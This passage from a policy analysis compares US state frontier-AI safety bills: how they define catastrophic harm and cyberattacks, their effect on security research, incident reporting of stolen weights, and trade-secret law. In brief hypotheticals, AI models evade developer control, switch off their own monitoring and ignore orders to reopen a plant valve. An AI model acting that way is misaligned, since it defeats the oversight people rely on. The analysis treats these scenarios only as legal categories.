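Both parts of the definition are necessary. The first protects security testing. Companies often hire specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Under this definition, these tests are not cyberattacks, even if a model runs one unsupervised and accidentally crashes a server. In the other three states, a developer would have to argue that the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack" excludes a break-in that the owner requested.

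The second part excludes some attacks. If a model secretly copies a drug company's research files, the files become less confidential but remain accurate and available to the company. That isn't a cyberattack in Connecticut, although it might be theft. A flood of traffic that knocks a payment network offline clearly impairs its availability, but it's less clear that the attacker has "accessed" the network.

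New Jersey's bill and the earlier RAISE print do not mention cyberattacks, according to *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Under such texts, a cyberattack counts only if it fits another listed harm, usually crimes that a model commits by itself. This avoids the problem of defining a cyberattack, because criminal law already separates authorized access from hacking.

### The effect on security research

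*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* argues that these laws may hinder legitimate testing even though none of them regulates researchers. An authorized test is extremely unlikely to do enough harm to reach the threshold. But when someone asks a model to find a way into a server, the developer cannot see what the outcome will be, and a tester and a criminal may type the same words. The developer therefore restricts the model's ability to find ways into servers, which also limits testers despite the high threshold.

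The argument has five steps:

1. State law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is in the text of the California, New York and Illinois laws.
2. The framework must address the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because the definition lists them. This follows closely from the text, although the laws let each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities.
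3. The developer must describe how it mitigates the risk. This is also in the text.
4. The mitigations block legitimate work too. Here the article relies on draft guidance from January 2025 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST wrote that uses of a model such as probing systems "may not be easily distinguished" as research or misuse without more context. Its suggested measures include training models to refuse, filtering requests and monitoring accounts.
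5. State law makes developers restrict models more than they already did. This is an inference, and the article labels it as one.

The whole argument depends on the fifth step, because developers were refusing such requests before any of these laws existed. The article's best evidence that the filters came first is an intrusion that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated in July 2026. Commercial models blocked its first attempts at analysis, and its staff switched to a model on their own machines. California's law had already been in force for six months, so the episode cannot separate the law's effect from the companies' earlier caution.

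The inference is still plausible, because a company's lawyers will find it easier to defend a refusal than a successful attack, particularly when the company has promised in a public document to manage that risk. But the enacted laws let a large developer write its own framework, which can include a program for verified testers. NIST also suggested giving "verified organizations" early access to a model's ability to find software flaws, which would help established firms more than a researcher who works alone.

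The article proposes that other states copy Connecticut's authorization wording. It also proposes a sentence saying that the law does not require developers to restrict good-faith research on systems the user is authorized to test. The second proposal would probably help more, because a developer's lawyers could cite that sentence when they allow a doubtful request. A better definition of "cyberattack" would not help the developer determine whether a particular user has permission.

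Connecticut's frontier section does not require a safety framework, although the article includes the state among those that do. Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack therefore affects which dangers employees may report under the whistleblower rules, but not what a developer must plan for.

### Leaving out evasion of control

Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out models that evade the control of their developer or user, so it covers two of the three kinds of conduct in the other enacted laws.

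Connecticut's omission matters only when nothing else on the list applies. If a model escapes its developer and then steals from a bank, the harm is still covered as theft without oversight. But if the model at the chemical plant ignored orders to reopen the valve and a court found no crime, the deaths might count under California's law but not under Connecticut's.

This also creates a mismatch within Connecticut's whistleblower rules. An employee responsible for the risk of losing control of a model is a "covered employee" if that loss would result in death or bodily injury. But the special protection applies only to dangers from a catastrophic risk, which no longer includes evasion of control. An engineer who finds that a model can switch off its own monitoring is therefore a covered employee, but to get the protection might have to show that the model could also help with a weapon or commit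 a listed crime.

Evasion can reasonably be left off a list of harms because escaping control is a way of causing harm, not a harm in itself. The amendment to HB 3506 moved evasion from the definition to the matters that a developer's tests must take into account. Michigan HB 4668 and the earlier print of the RAISE Act also treat it as a subject for testing. This approach still addresses the danger without requiring a court to decide exactly when a model has "evaded" someone. Connecticut's frontier section requires no testing, so evasion appears there only in the rules on employees.

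The Massachusetts Senate has kept California's definition but widened what outsiders must examine. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224*, an amendment to the Senate's economic development bill, would require a large developer to have an independent evaluation at least every 120 days. The evaluation would cover each type of catastrophic risk and how far the developer's models can automate AI research, an ability that is not on the list of harms.

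### Information that is already public

Most of these definitions exclude harm from information that people could find elsewhere, but they differ on what counts as elsewhere. Three of the four enacted laws don't count any foundation model as another source. Connecticut's law rules out only "the foundation model", which seems to mean the particular model that gave the information.

This one-word difference could matter a great deal. Suppose two companies' public chatbots both explain how to make a certain toxin, and no website does. In Connecticut, each company could point to the other's chatbot, and the definition would exclude the risk from both. A court might avoid that result by holding that a chatbot's answer is not "publicly accessible" until someone publishes it.

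SB 1047 had a third version of the exclusion, which applied only if the information was reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model or its derivatives. A small model that the bill didn't cover could therefore count as another source. But a paper that only a trained chemist could find might not have counted as accessible, so the exclusion was narrower for specialist knowledge. This narrower exclusion seems better for weapons, because much of the danger comes from a model's ability to find and explain information that only experts could use before.

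### Adding child safety

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (HB 4705) uses "covered risk" to mean either catastrophic risk or "child safety risk", which are very different. It defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as the enacted laws, but harm to a single child is enough for a child safety risk.

A child safety risk is a material and foreseeable risk that a chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The definition includes self-harm and covers only chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and are likely to attract minors. Providers would have to report a child's death or bodily injury within 15 days. They would not have to report severe emotional distress, but their published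 plans would have to address it.

One reason to cover catastrophic risks and harm to children in the same bill is that a single company often has both problems, and the same plan, reporting office and ban on misleading statements can serve for both. Another is that regulators can examine harm to children now, while a catastrophe may never happen. But the two problems require different expertise, since a specialist in pathogens may know little about teenage depression. Opponents of either part may also vote against the whole bill.

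Joining them also produced a drafting gap, probably unintentionally. HB 4705 imposes duties on any "large chatbot provider" with at least $25 million in revenue, but its definition of child safety risk covers only a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operates. A company that runs a companion app on somebody else's model could therefore argue that its product poses no child safety risk under the bill's definition.

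Connecticut covered AI companions and catastrophic risk in one act but gave them separate sections and definitions. The companion rules address suicide and self-harm directly, without changing the definition of catastrophic risk.

HB 4705 also treats incident reports differently. It would require a developer to report theft or inadvertent release of a frontier model's weights even if no one was injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk would have to be reported only if the actual harm passed the 50-person or $1 billion threshold. So if the police stopped an attack with a model-designed pathogen after ten deaths, the developer would not have to report it as this kind of incident. The enacted laws leave open whether such an attack would count.

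### When the definition protects the developer

In most of these bills, a wider definition of harm gives developers more obligations. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, or SB 3444, a wider definition would instead protect developers from more lawsuits, because the bill provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it meets certain conditions.

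The developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at release. The protocol only needs to contain a "high-level summary" of each subject. On a literal reading, a company that followed its protocol until launch day and ignored it afterward would keep the protection.

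A developer with a substantially similar protocol can also qualify by agreeing to follow certain European Union requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models under an agreement. The publication requirements do not apply if the developer does not reasonably foresee a material difference in abilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

The bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or through a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. The definition includes crimes of ordinary negligence, so it covers more crimes than SB 1047 or the RAISE Act. This breadth favors the developer, though it would favor the public in a bill that imposed duties.

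The threshold can also protect a developer from liability because the harm was greater. If a developer's carelessness contributes to an attack that kills 99 people and injures nobody else, the families can sue under ordinary law, but if one more person dies, the developer may be immune. In court, the company would argue that the harm met the threshold, and the victims would argue that it did not. An open-ended clause like the one in SB 1047 would make this worse, since the company could claim immunity for any disaster of "comparable severity".

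The argument for such a bill is that one lawsuit over a catastrophe could bankrupt a developer that had taken sensible precautions, and that promising protection encourages companies to publish their safety practices. US law has long limited the liability of nuclear power companies for a similar reason. But the nuclear statute also requires operators to carry insurance and pay into a shared fund for victims. SB 3444 creates no such fund, so the victims of a merely careless developer might have no one to sue except the attacker.

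SB 3444 also does not require an outside audit of whether the developer followed its protocol, so a court deciding on immunity would depend heavily on the developer's own records. Capitol News Illinois reported that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audits in SB 315, the bill Illinois enacted, because auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors regulation, supported the audits.

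### Where the bills stand

The pending bills have moved little since the summer. The table gives the status of the Michigan and Massachusetts bills and Illinois HB 3506 as of August 24, 2026. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) records the New Jersey referrals.

| Bill | Status |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Repealed and replaced by S8828 before it took effect |
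| Michigan HB 4668 | In the House Communications and Technology Committee since March 19, 2026 |
| New Jersey A5275 and S4446 | In committee in each chamber since June 2026 |
| Massachusetts S3228 and H5576 | In a conference committee since July 30, 2026 |
| Illinois HB 3506 | In the House Rules Committee since April 11, 2025 |
| Illinois HB 4705 and SB 3444 | Introduced but not enacted |

According to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025), a committee approved HB 3506 by 7 votes to 4, and the bill reached its second reading in the House before returning to the Rules Committee. It gained another sponsor in January 2026, but Illinois has since enacted SB 315, a frontier AI law with the narrower cyberattack wording.

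In Massachusetts, the frontier provisions are in the Senate's version of a large economic development bill, and negotiators from the two chambers must decide whether to keep them. Bills in Massachusetts, Michigan and Illinois lapse if they don't pass before the current legislatures end around the turn of the year. New Jersey's session continues through 2027, so its bill, which has a 25-death threshold, has the most time left to pass.

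## Why drafters cover only the gravest harms

The enacted laws are narrow in three ways that people often confuse. They cover only certain kinds of harm, such as deaths from a biological weapon or losses from an unsupervised cyberattack. They set a harm threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. And most of the incidents developers must report involve harm that has already happened.

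A legislature could make any one of these choices without the others. It could require reports of every theft by an AI model, however small, or of grave dangers that haven't hurt anyone yet. The frontier AI framework already deals with such dangers, because a large developer has to plan for a catastrophe before it happens.

The injury requirement for stolen weights affects only when a theft must be reported. Any injury satisfies it, however minor and however it comes about, so the requirement doesn't limit reporting to large harms or to a particular kind of harm. A good reason to ignore small or familiar harms therefore doesn't justify waiting until someone gets hurt before reporting a theft.

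### From the SB 1047 veto to the enacted laws

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. The bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm from models they directly controlled and required developers to be able to turn those models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted at length, Newsom argued that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized models, he said, might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and he thought it was not based on evidence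 about how AI systems were developing.

Newsom did not object that the bill reached beyond the gravest harms. If anything, his point about critical decisions and sensitive data suggests an interest in more ordinary ones. He also wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", which is an argument against requiring harm first. The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly meant having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair description of SB 53 but understates SB 1047, which would also have barred the release of unreasonably risky models.

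After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) set out the group's conclusions. It endorsed no particular bill, but recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, an approach it summed up as "trust but verify".

Senator Wiener built SB 53 on those recommendations. The July version, which made any theft of weights reportable, passed the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection by 10 votes to 0. Lawmakers then cut the bill back. According to the committee, they changed the definitions of harm, but also dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed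 contractors from the whistleblower protections.

They also softened the bill's findings, the opening statements in which a legislature explains its purpose. The July version cited "growing evidence" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, while the enacted text in AGORA refers only to "concern" that it could. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

New York's legislature had passed the first version of the RAISE Act that June, but the bill didn't reach Governor Hochul until December. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her opening proposal in the negotiations as "nearly verbatim to California SB 53". The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, won back the 72-hour deadline, more detailed frameworks and a new state office. They lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a test based on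 computing costs that would have covered well-funded companies with little revenue, including some in China.

Hochul's stated objection was that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". The lawyers Berman and Oberfield (2025) concluded in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* that her amendments had "dampened considerably" the act's reach. New York thus acquired the injury requirement when it copied a whole text from California, and neither her objection nor the list of what the sponsors won and lost deals with theft of model weights.

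Illinois kept the same definitions but added the yearly audits that California had dropped. A state can therefore define harm narrowly and still check closely whether developers keep their promises.

### The drafters' reasons

The table shows which of the three choices each reason supports.

| Reason | Certain kinds of harm | Very large harm | Harm that has already happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repair some harms afterward | Partly | Yes | No, it favors acting earlier |
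| The law should address risks that AI adds | Yes | No | No |
| Other laws deal with ordinary harms | Yes | Partly | No |
| Small firms need protection from heavy duties | No | Slightly | Slightly |
| Duties should be clear | Yes | Yes | Only in comparison with a test of increased risk |
| A narrow bill can win agreement | Yes | Yes | Perhaps |

One reason to cover only the gravest harms is that they may be too large to repair. Bommasani and colleagues warn that powerful AI could cause "severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois act with Representative Daniel Didech, similarly said in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats that the state should have safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

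After an ordinary accident, a court can order compensation, and the risk of having to pay it gives companies a reason to be careful. Neither the compensation nor the incentive works as well when the harm is greater than a company can pay for. A developer with $600 million in revenue could not cover $5 billion in damage, and no payment can compensate people who have died. This is a good reason to treat very large harms differently, though it applies more strongly to mass deaths than to a $1 billion property loss, which the richest developers could afford.

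**Risks that AI adds.** The working group recommended that lawmakers focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines already created. In its analyses of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presents the list of harms as an application of that principle. Each item describes something that once required an expert but that a frontier model might now do or help a novice do. According to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*, Bores said that the "same pathways" that might let AI cure diseases could also let it build a biological weapon.

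Trade groups used the marginal risk principle against the July bill, pointing out that criminals already disrupted infrastructure with ransomware. The later limit to cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight partly addresses this objection, because people were directing cyberattacks long before frontier models existed. But marginal risk doesn't explain the harm threshold, since a model that steals $10 million by itself is doing something just as new as one that steals $2 billion.

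The working group also wrote that dealing with AI's harms does not necessarily require new, AI-specific powers. Fair-lending law still applies to a bank that uses a model to discriminate among borrowers, but few existing laws require a company to check whether its chatbot could help someone make a pathogen. This supports limiting AI security laws to unusual harms, provided that other laws cover the rest.

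**Sparing small firms.** According to the findings in AGORA, the law should alert the public to serious risks "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The computing and revenue thresholds already spare smaller companies most of that burden. Narrowing the harms saves developers some planning, but the amount is the same for small and large companies. However, according to the same findings, smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and more legislation may then be necessary.

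Another reason to cover only the gravest harms is to make duties clear. Hochul's complaint about specificity reflects this concern. *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, argued that the first RAISE Act gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. A closed list of harms and a numerical threshold are easier to apply than a term like "unreasonable risk". The July committee analysis said that the high threshold meant the bill would cover "only the most dire situations".

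Clarity is only a limited argument for the injury requirement. It is easier to establish whether somebody has been injured than whether a theft has increased the risk of disaster, which was the test under SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act. But the July version of SB 53 was clearer than either, because it depended only on whether someone had accessed, copied or altered the weights without permission. The enacted version also depends on whether the theft caused an injury somewhere in the world, which is harder to establish. Wiener called the reportable incidents "carefully defined" in his statements on both the July and the September versions.

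**Room for agreement.** Legislators could point to support for SB 53 from Anthropic, a developer that the law would cover. Anthropic praised the bill's reliance on disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It was also the first AI laboratory to support the Illinois bill, which Edly-Allen called bipartisan.

The concessions won over fewer opponents than one might expect. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress as opposed, and the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies as opposed unless lawmakers made further changes. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. But the California Chamber and its allies discussed the September 5 amendments in their letter and still wanted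 lighter penalties and more time to investigate incidents.

The sponsors' own comparisons fit poorly with the enacted definitions. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, Gounardes (2025) likened AI without safeguards to a car without seatbelts or airbags. In a co-written opinion article, Bores (2025) compared the RAISE Act to building codes and to inspections for asbestos and lead. These comparisons support acting before anyone is hurt, since an inspector who finds asbestos doesn't wait for a tenant to fall ill. But they give little support for a threshold of 50 casualties, because seatbelts and inspections mostly prevent harm to a few people at a time.

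### What is known about the lobbying

Industry groups clearly tried to weaken or stop these bills. The California committee printed their letters and wrote that lawmakers had narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". In New York, the R Street Institute (2025), a free-market think tank, published a joint letter in which several associations opposed the first RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes "major lobbying campaigns" over SB 1047.

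Other claims of industry influence have weaker evidence. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an article by a supporter of the bill, reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against it. The article also says the firm "reportedly" called legislators, which is hearsay. Route Fifty attributes the changes to California's law to "wealthy and powerful AI developers" but cites no document as evidence. The same Route Fifty article quotes Gounardes as telling City & State, a New York news outlet, that technology and venture capital interests were trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws". He was at the negotiations, but he also lost on several points.

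No letter printed in California contains a specific objection to reporting the theft of a developer's own weights, so industry did not necessarily ask for the injury requirement. Drafters may have added it in response to a private request, or staff may have applied a general instruction to limit reports to actual harm without thinking much about theft.

### Objections that the laws cover too little

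The most obvious omission is everyday harm. Suppose fraudsters use a chatbot to cheat 10 million people out of $200 each. The $2 billion loss is twice the harm threshold, but none of it counts, because people directed the frauds and each was a separate incident. The laws also leave out a chatbot's encouragement of a teenager's self-harm and discrimination by software that screens job applicants.

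This objection is stronger because the enacted laws concentrate on the risks with weaker evidence. Drawing on an international scientific report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that scams, fake sexual images, bias and privacy violations had already caused clear harm, while the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control was "unclear but growing".

Defenders of this narrow focus can answer that weaker evidence about the gravest harms is a reason to require disclosure. Victims of fraud can describe what happened to them, but companies know far more than the government does about their models' dangerous abilities. The Secure AI Project and other supporters of SB 53 made this argument in July, writing that the bill would help the state "gather more evidence" about such risks.

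This argument seems enough to justify a separate law for catastrophes, but not inaction on other harms. It is more convincing for fraud and discrimination, which older laws already address, than for new harms such as a child's dependence on an AI companion, for which Connecticut wrote separate rules.

Another complaint is that the injury requirement prevents early warning. A developer's security staff will usually discover a theft long before the developer learns of any injury. The state could use that time to alert federal agencies, warn other developers about the intruder's methods or prepare hospitals for a particular danger. Under the enacted laws, the state has that time only if the developer reports the theft voluntarily.

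New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists cybersecurity "to prevent model theft" among the subjects of a developer's safety plan. One could argue, then, that the framework provides the early protection and that incident reports are meant for learning from harm. But a plan to prevent theft does not help the authorities after a theft has occurred.

### Objections that the laws cover too much

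Industry groups, by contrast, argued that the harms were speculative. Chamber of Progress wrote that SB 53 would make companies prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms". In their joint letter, the R Street Institute and its co-signers called the first RAISE Act's benefits speculative and its costs real. They also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a computing project run with New York's universities, if the models were so dangerous.

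That question raises a fair point, since a thief could misuse a university's model as easily as a company's. But it shows at most that the exemption was too wide, and the danger could still be real.

As for speculation, Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would cause great harm without watching one explode. They also cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both date from the spring of 2025, and models have become much more capable since. Test results are a reasonable basis for asking companies to explain their precautions, even though they don't prove that an attack will happen.

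Chamber of Progress also predicted that the bill could push AI development "out of state or abroad". Moving would not help a company much, because New York's act covers models deployed in the state, so the company would have to give up its New York customers too. The duties are also light compared with the cost of training a model. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes Bores as saying that the first RAISE Act held companies "to even less than what they promised" voluntarily. Anthropic likewise told California legislators that SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its rivals follow those practices too, but that interest doesn't affect how much they cost.

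The last objection is that Congress should regulate frontier AI, because a pandemic or cyberattack would not stop at a state line and companies should not face 50 sets of rules. Many supporters of the state laws agree that Congress should act. Anthropic wrote in its letter that federal action would be ideal but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Even in his veto message, Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act, but that legal risk is separate from whether states should regulate AI.

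Copying California's definitions reduces conflicts between state rules. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that states try to harmonize their laws for this reason, and it is probably the best defense of Hochul's decision to start from SB 53. The laws can still differ in some details without conflicting. New York chose a much shorter deadline for reports, and developers can comply with both states' laws by meeting the shorter one. Similarly, if one state required reports of all thefts, developers could comply with both laws by reporting every theft.

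### How other fields report near misses

Aviation safety depends heavily on reports of events that hurt nobody. Crashes are too rare for investigators to learn everything they need from them, and the same faults often cause less serious events first. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration and accepts confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others. A pilot who flies too close to another plane and then lands safely can report it. Some reports are compulsory. For example, airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of a fire in flight, even if the crew puts it out and nobody is hurt.

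Cybersecurity rules offer a closer comparison because they deal with stolen information. California's data breach law requires a business to notify residents when an unauthorized person acquires certain unencrypted personal information about them, whether or not the thief has used it. The federal Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 treats a substantial loss of confidentiality as a serious incident in itself. A developer must therefore notify its customers if an intruder takes a list of their names and Social Security numbers, but SB 53 doesn't require it to report the theft of its most powerful model's weights until someone is hurt.

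People who hear about a data breach can freeze their credit or change their passwords, but they can do little about stolen model weights. The government can do more, because California's Office of Emergency Services may pass incident reports to federal agencies, which can investigate foreign intelligence services and criminal groups.

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that reporting systems also have costs and limits. They cite an estimate that the federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing compulsory reports, though they think the benefits probably exceed that. The agency's system covers a large part of the economy, whereas only a few companies train frontier models. They also note that people often fail to file compulsory reports, such as those on bad reactions to vaccines. Aviation reporting systems reduce this problem by offering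 confidentiality and limited immunity to people who come forward. A state that required reports of every theft might need similar protections to persuade companies to look hard for intruders.

Theft of a model's weights is more serious than a near miss, such as two planes passing too close and landing safely, because the danger continues for as long as the stolen copy exists. Even a reporting system that ignored near misses would have reason to include weight theft.

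### Testing the injury requirement

The working group's advice on incident reporting is the strongest support for the injury requirement. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with "a tightly defined set of harms", because overly broad criteria in other fields had buried important reports among trivial ones. The July version of SB 53 was too broad in this way. It covered any "unauthorized access" to weights, so an engineer who briefly opened the wrong folder might have caused a reportable incident.

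But the injury requirement excludes serious thefts as well as trivial cases like the engineer's mistake. It does not cover a foreign intelligence service that copies an entire model and keeps it for later use. Drafters could instead have excluded the trivial cases by limiting the duty to theft and accidental release, as the pending Illinois bill HB 4705 does, or by requiring evidence of increased risk, as SB 1047 did.

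The working group also meant the criteria to start narrow, with frequent reviews to decide whether to widen them. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of how it defines frontier developers and frontier models, but not of how it defines incidents. If that definition proved too narrow, California would need a new bill to correct it, with no scheduled review to prompt one.

Uncertainty about the facts doesn't justify the requirement either. The trade groups said that companies might not know enough within 15 days, but a California report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of the model, and the developer can amend it later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a similar solution from Hochul's memorandum. If an unaffiliated company has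 modified a model, the original developer's report may describe the limits of what it knows. A developer could report a theft in the same way.

The short form also weakens the argument for requiring less of small firms. The September text extended incident reporting to frontier developers with little revenue, but a company that can pay for more than 10^26 operations of training has the resources to write a few paragraphs about the theft of the resulting model.

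The trade groups' fear of leaks deserves more weight. They warned that spies and criminals might target the files of the Office of Emergency Services, and a detailed account of a theft could help the next thief. But a short report need not explain how the intruder got in, and reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from California's public records law. The legislature also requires companies to send the same office regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and those summaries may be just as sensitive.

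The remaining reason is political. After one veto, Wiener had grounds to fear another, and nobody can know whether Newsom would have signed a bill that required reports of every theft. If the bill could not have become law without the injury requirement, accepting it may have been sensible. The unanimous committee vote in July suggests that the bill didn't need the requirement to get through that committee, but the full Assembly and the governor had yet to decide. A need to compromise can explain why supporters accepted the requirement, but it doesn't show that the requirement is good policy. New York and Illinois, which were free to write their own versions, had less need of it.

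The requirement also conflicts with the law's stated purpose. According to the findings in AGORA, timely reporting is essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". The findings did not include that sentence in July, when every theft was reportable. Lawmakers added it during the same weeks in which they limited required reporting to thefts that had led to death or injury.

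None of the drafters' reasons justifies the injury requirement on its merits, although several justify a list of unusual harms and a high threshold for planning. The laws already require a developer to report a model's deception if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", whether or not anyone is hurt. A modest amendment would fix most of the problem by requiring developers to report a theft if it either causes injury or meets that test. They would then have to report an intelligence service copying the model, but not an engineer opening the wrong folder.

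## Which other laws apply when an event falls outside the definition

The case for a short list of grave harms assumes that other laws cover the rest, which is only partly true for theft. Several laws punish people who steal from an AI company or let the company sue them, and these laws protect much more than model weights. But few require the company to tell a government what was stolen.

### Trade secret and espionage law

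Federal law defines a trade secret broadly enough to include model weights, training data, code and methods. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. A record of failed experiments can also qualify, because it could save a rival from repeating them.

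Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who acquires it by improper means, such as theft or bribery. The act doesn't require that anyone be hurt or that the loss reach a minimum amount. A court can award damages and forbid the defendant to use the information. In extraordinary cases, it can have officers seize a drive before the defendant learns of the lawsuit. A developer whose engineer took its model weights to a rival start-up would therefore have a strong claim. A claim over distillation would be weaker, because the act permits reverse engineering.

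The company can also choose to do nothing, perhaps to avoid publicity or because it fears that the defendant would use a lawsuit to examine its security. If it kept the weights on a badly protected server, a court could decide that it had not taken reasonable measures to protect them, so they were never a trade secret.

Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, a person who steals a trade secret to benefit someone other than its owner, knowing that this will injure the owner, faces up to 10 years in federal prison. The maximum is 15 years if the thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Both offenses include attempts, so someone who tries and fails to steal model weights can go to prison even though no state incident definition covers the attempt. Neither provision requires the victim to report anything.

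### The Linwei Ding case

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Justice Department, he began taking confidential files in May 2022. He pasted material from Google's source files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his personal cloud account. Within about a year he had taken more than 1,000 files. During that time he worked with one Chinese technology company and founded another.

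Google discovered the uploads only after it learned in late December 2023 that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. Prosecutors charged him with theft of trade secrets in March 2024 and added economic espionage in 2025. On January 29, 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts, seven of each offense.

The stolen files described Google's AI chips and the software that connects thousands of them into a supercomputer. None of the trade secrets in the case were model weights, so the theft entry in California's incident definition would not cover the same theft today.

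The case shows that trade secret law can punish a theft that AI security laws do not cover. But Google did not find the uploads until about 19 months after they began. The prosecution also depended on the defendant being in California, and a thief who stays abroad may never face trial.

### Computer crime law

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Someone who breaks into a computer and copies a model checkpoint clearly violates the Act.

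An engineer who is allowed to open a model's weights and copies them for a rival has probably not violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on exceeding authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a license plate for money had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. California's computer crime statute forbids taking or copying data without permission, and a federal appeals court has applied it to people who misuse a valid login.

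The federal act separately punishes anyone who intentionally damages a computer or its data without authorization. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity of data, so a saboteur who secretly alters a model's weights could be guilty even if the company had given him a login.

These statutes also don't require the victim to report the crime. Staying silent about someone else's federal crime is not normally an offense, although actively concealing a felony can be.

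### Laws that require notice

Every state has a data breach law, but these laws protect people whose personal information has been stolen, not companies that have lost valuable technology. The table lists them with other rules that might require an AI company to give notice of a theft.

| Rule | What triggers notice | Does theft of weights alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| State data breach laws | Someone acquires listed personal information, such as names with Social Security numbers | Usually not |
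| Securities and Exchange Commission rules | A company with publicly traded shares decides that a cybersecurity incident is material to investors | Perhaps, with public disclosure due four business days after that decision |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, under the rule proposed in 2024 | A covered company suffers a substantial loss of confidentiality | Probably, within 72 hours |
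| Defense Department contract clauses | An incident affects protected defense information or the systems that hold it | Only if the theft also affects that information or those systems |

Training data is more likely than weights to trigger a breach law. If an intruder takes a data set that includes customers' names and medical details, the developer may have to notify those customers. In California, it must also send the attorney general a sample of the notice if more than 500 residents are affected. A data set of public web pages would seldom contain the combination of details that breach laws cover.

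Models sometimes memorize personal information from their training data, so a state could argue that a thief who takes a model's weights has also acquired that information. But legislators wrote these laws for readable records, and a court would probably want proof that the thief could extract a particular person's details.

The critical infrastructure act comes closest to requiring reports of stolen weights. Its 2024 proposal covered companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology, so a leading AI developer would probably qualify. Reports go to the federal cybersecurity agency, not to a state. The act could also cover theft of code or methods, but it applies to cyber incidents in general, and a report need not address what a thief could do with the model.

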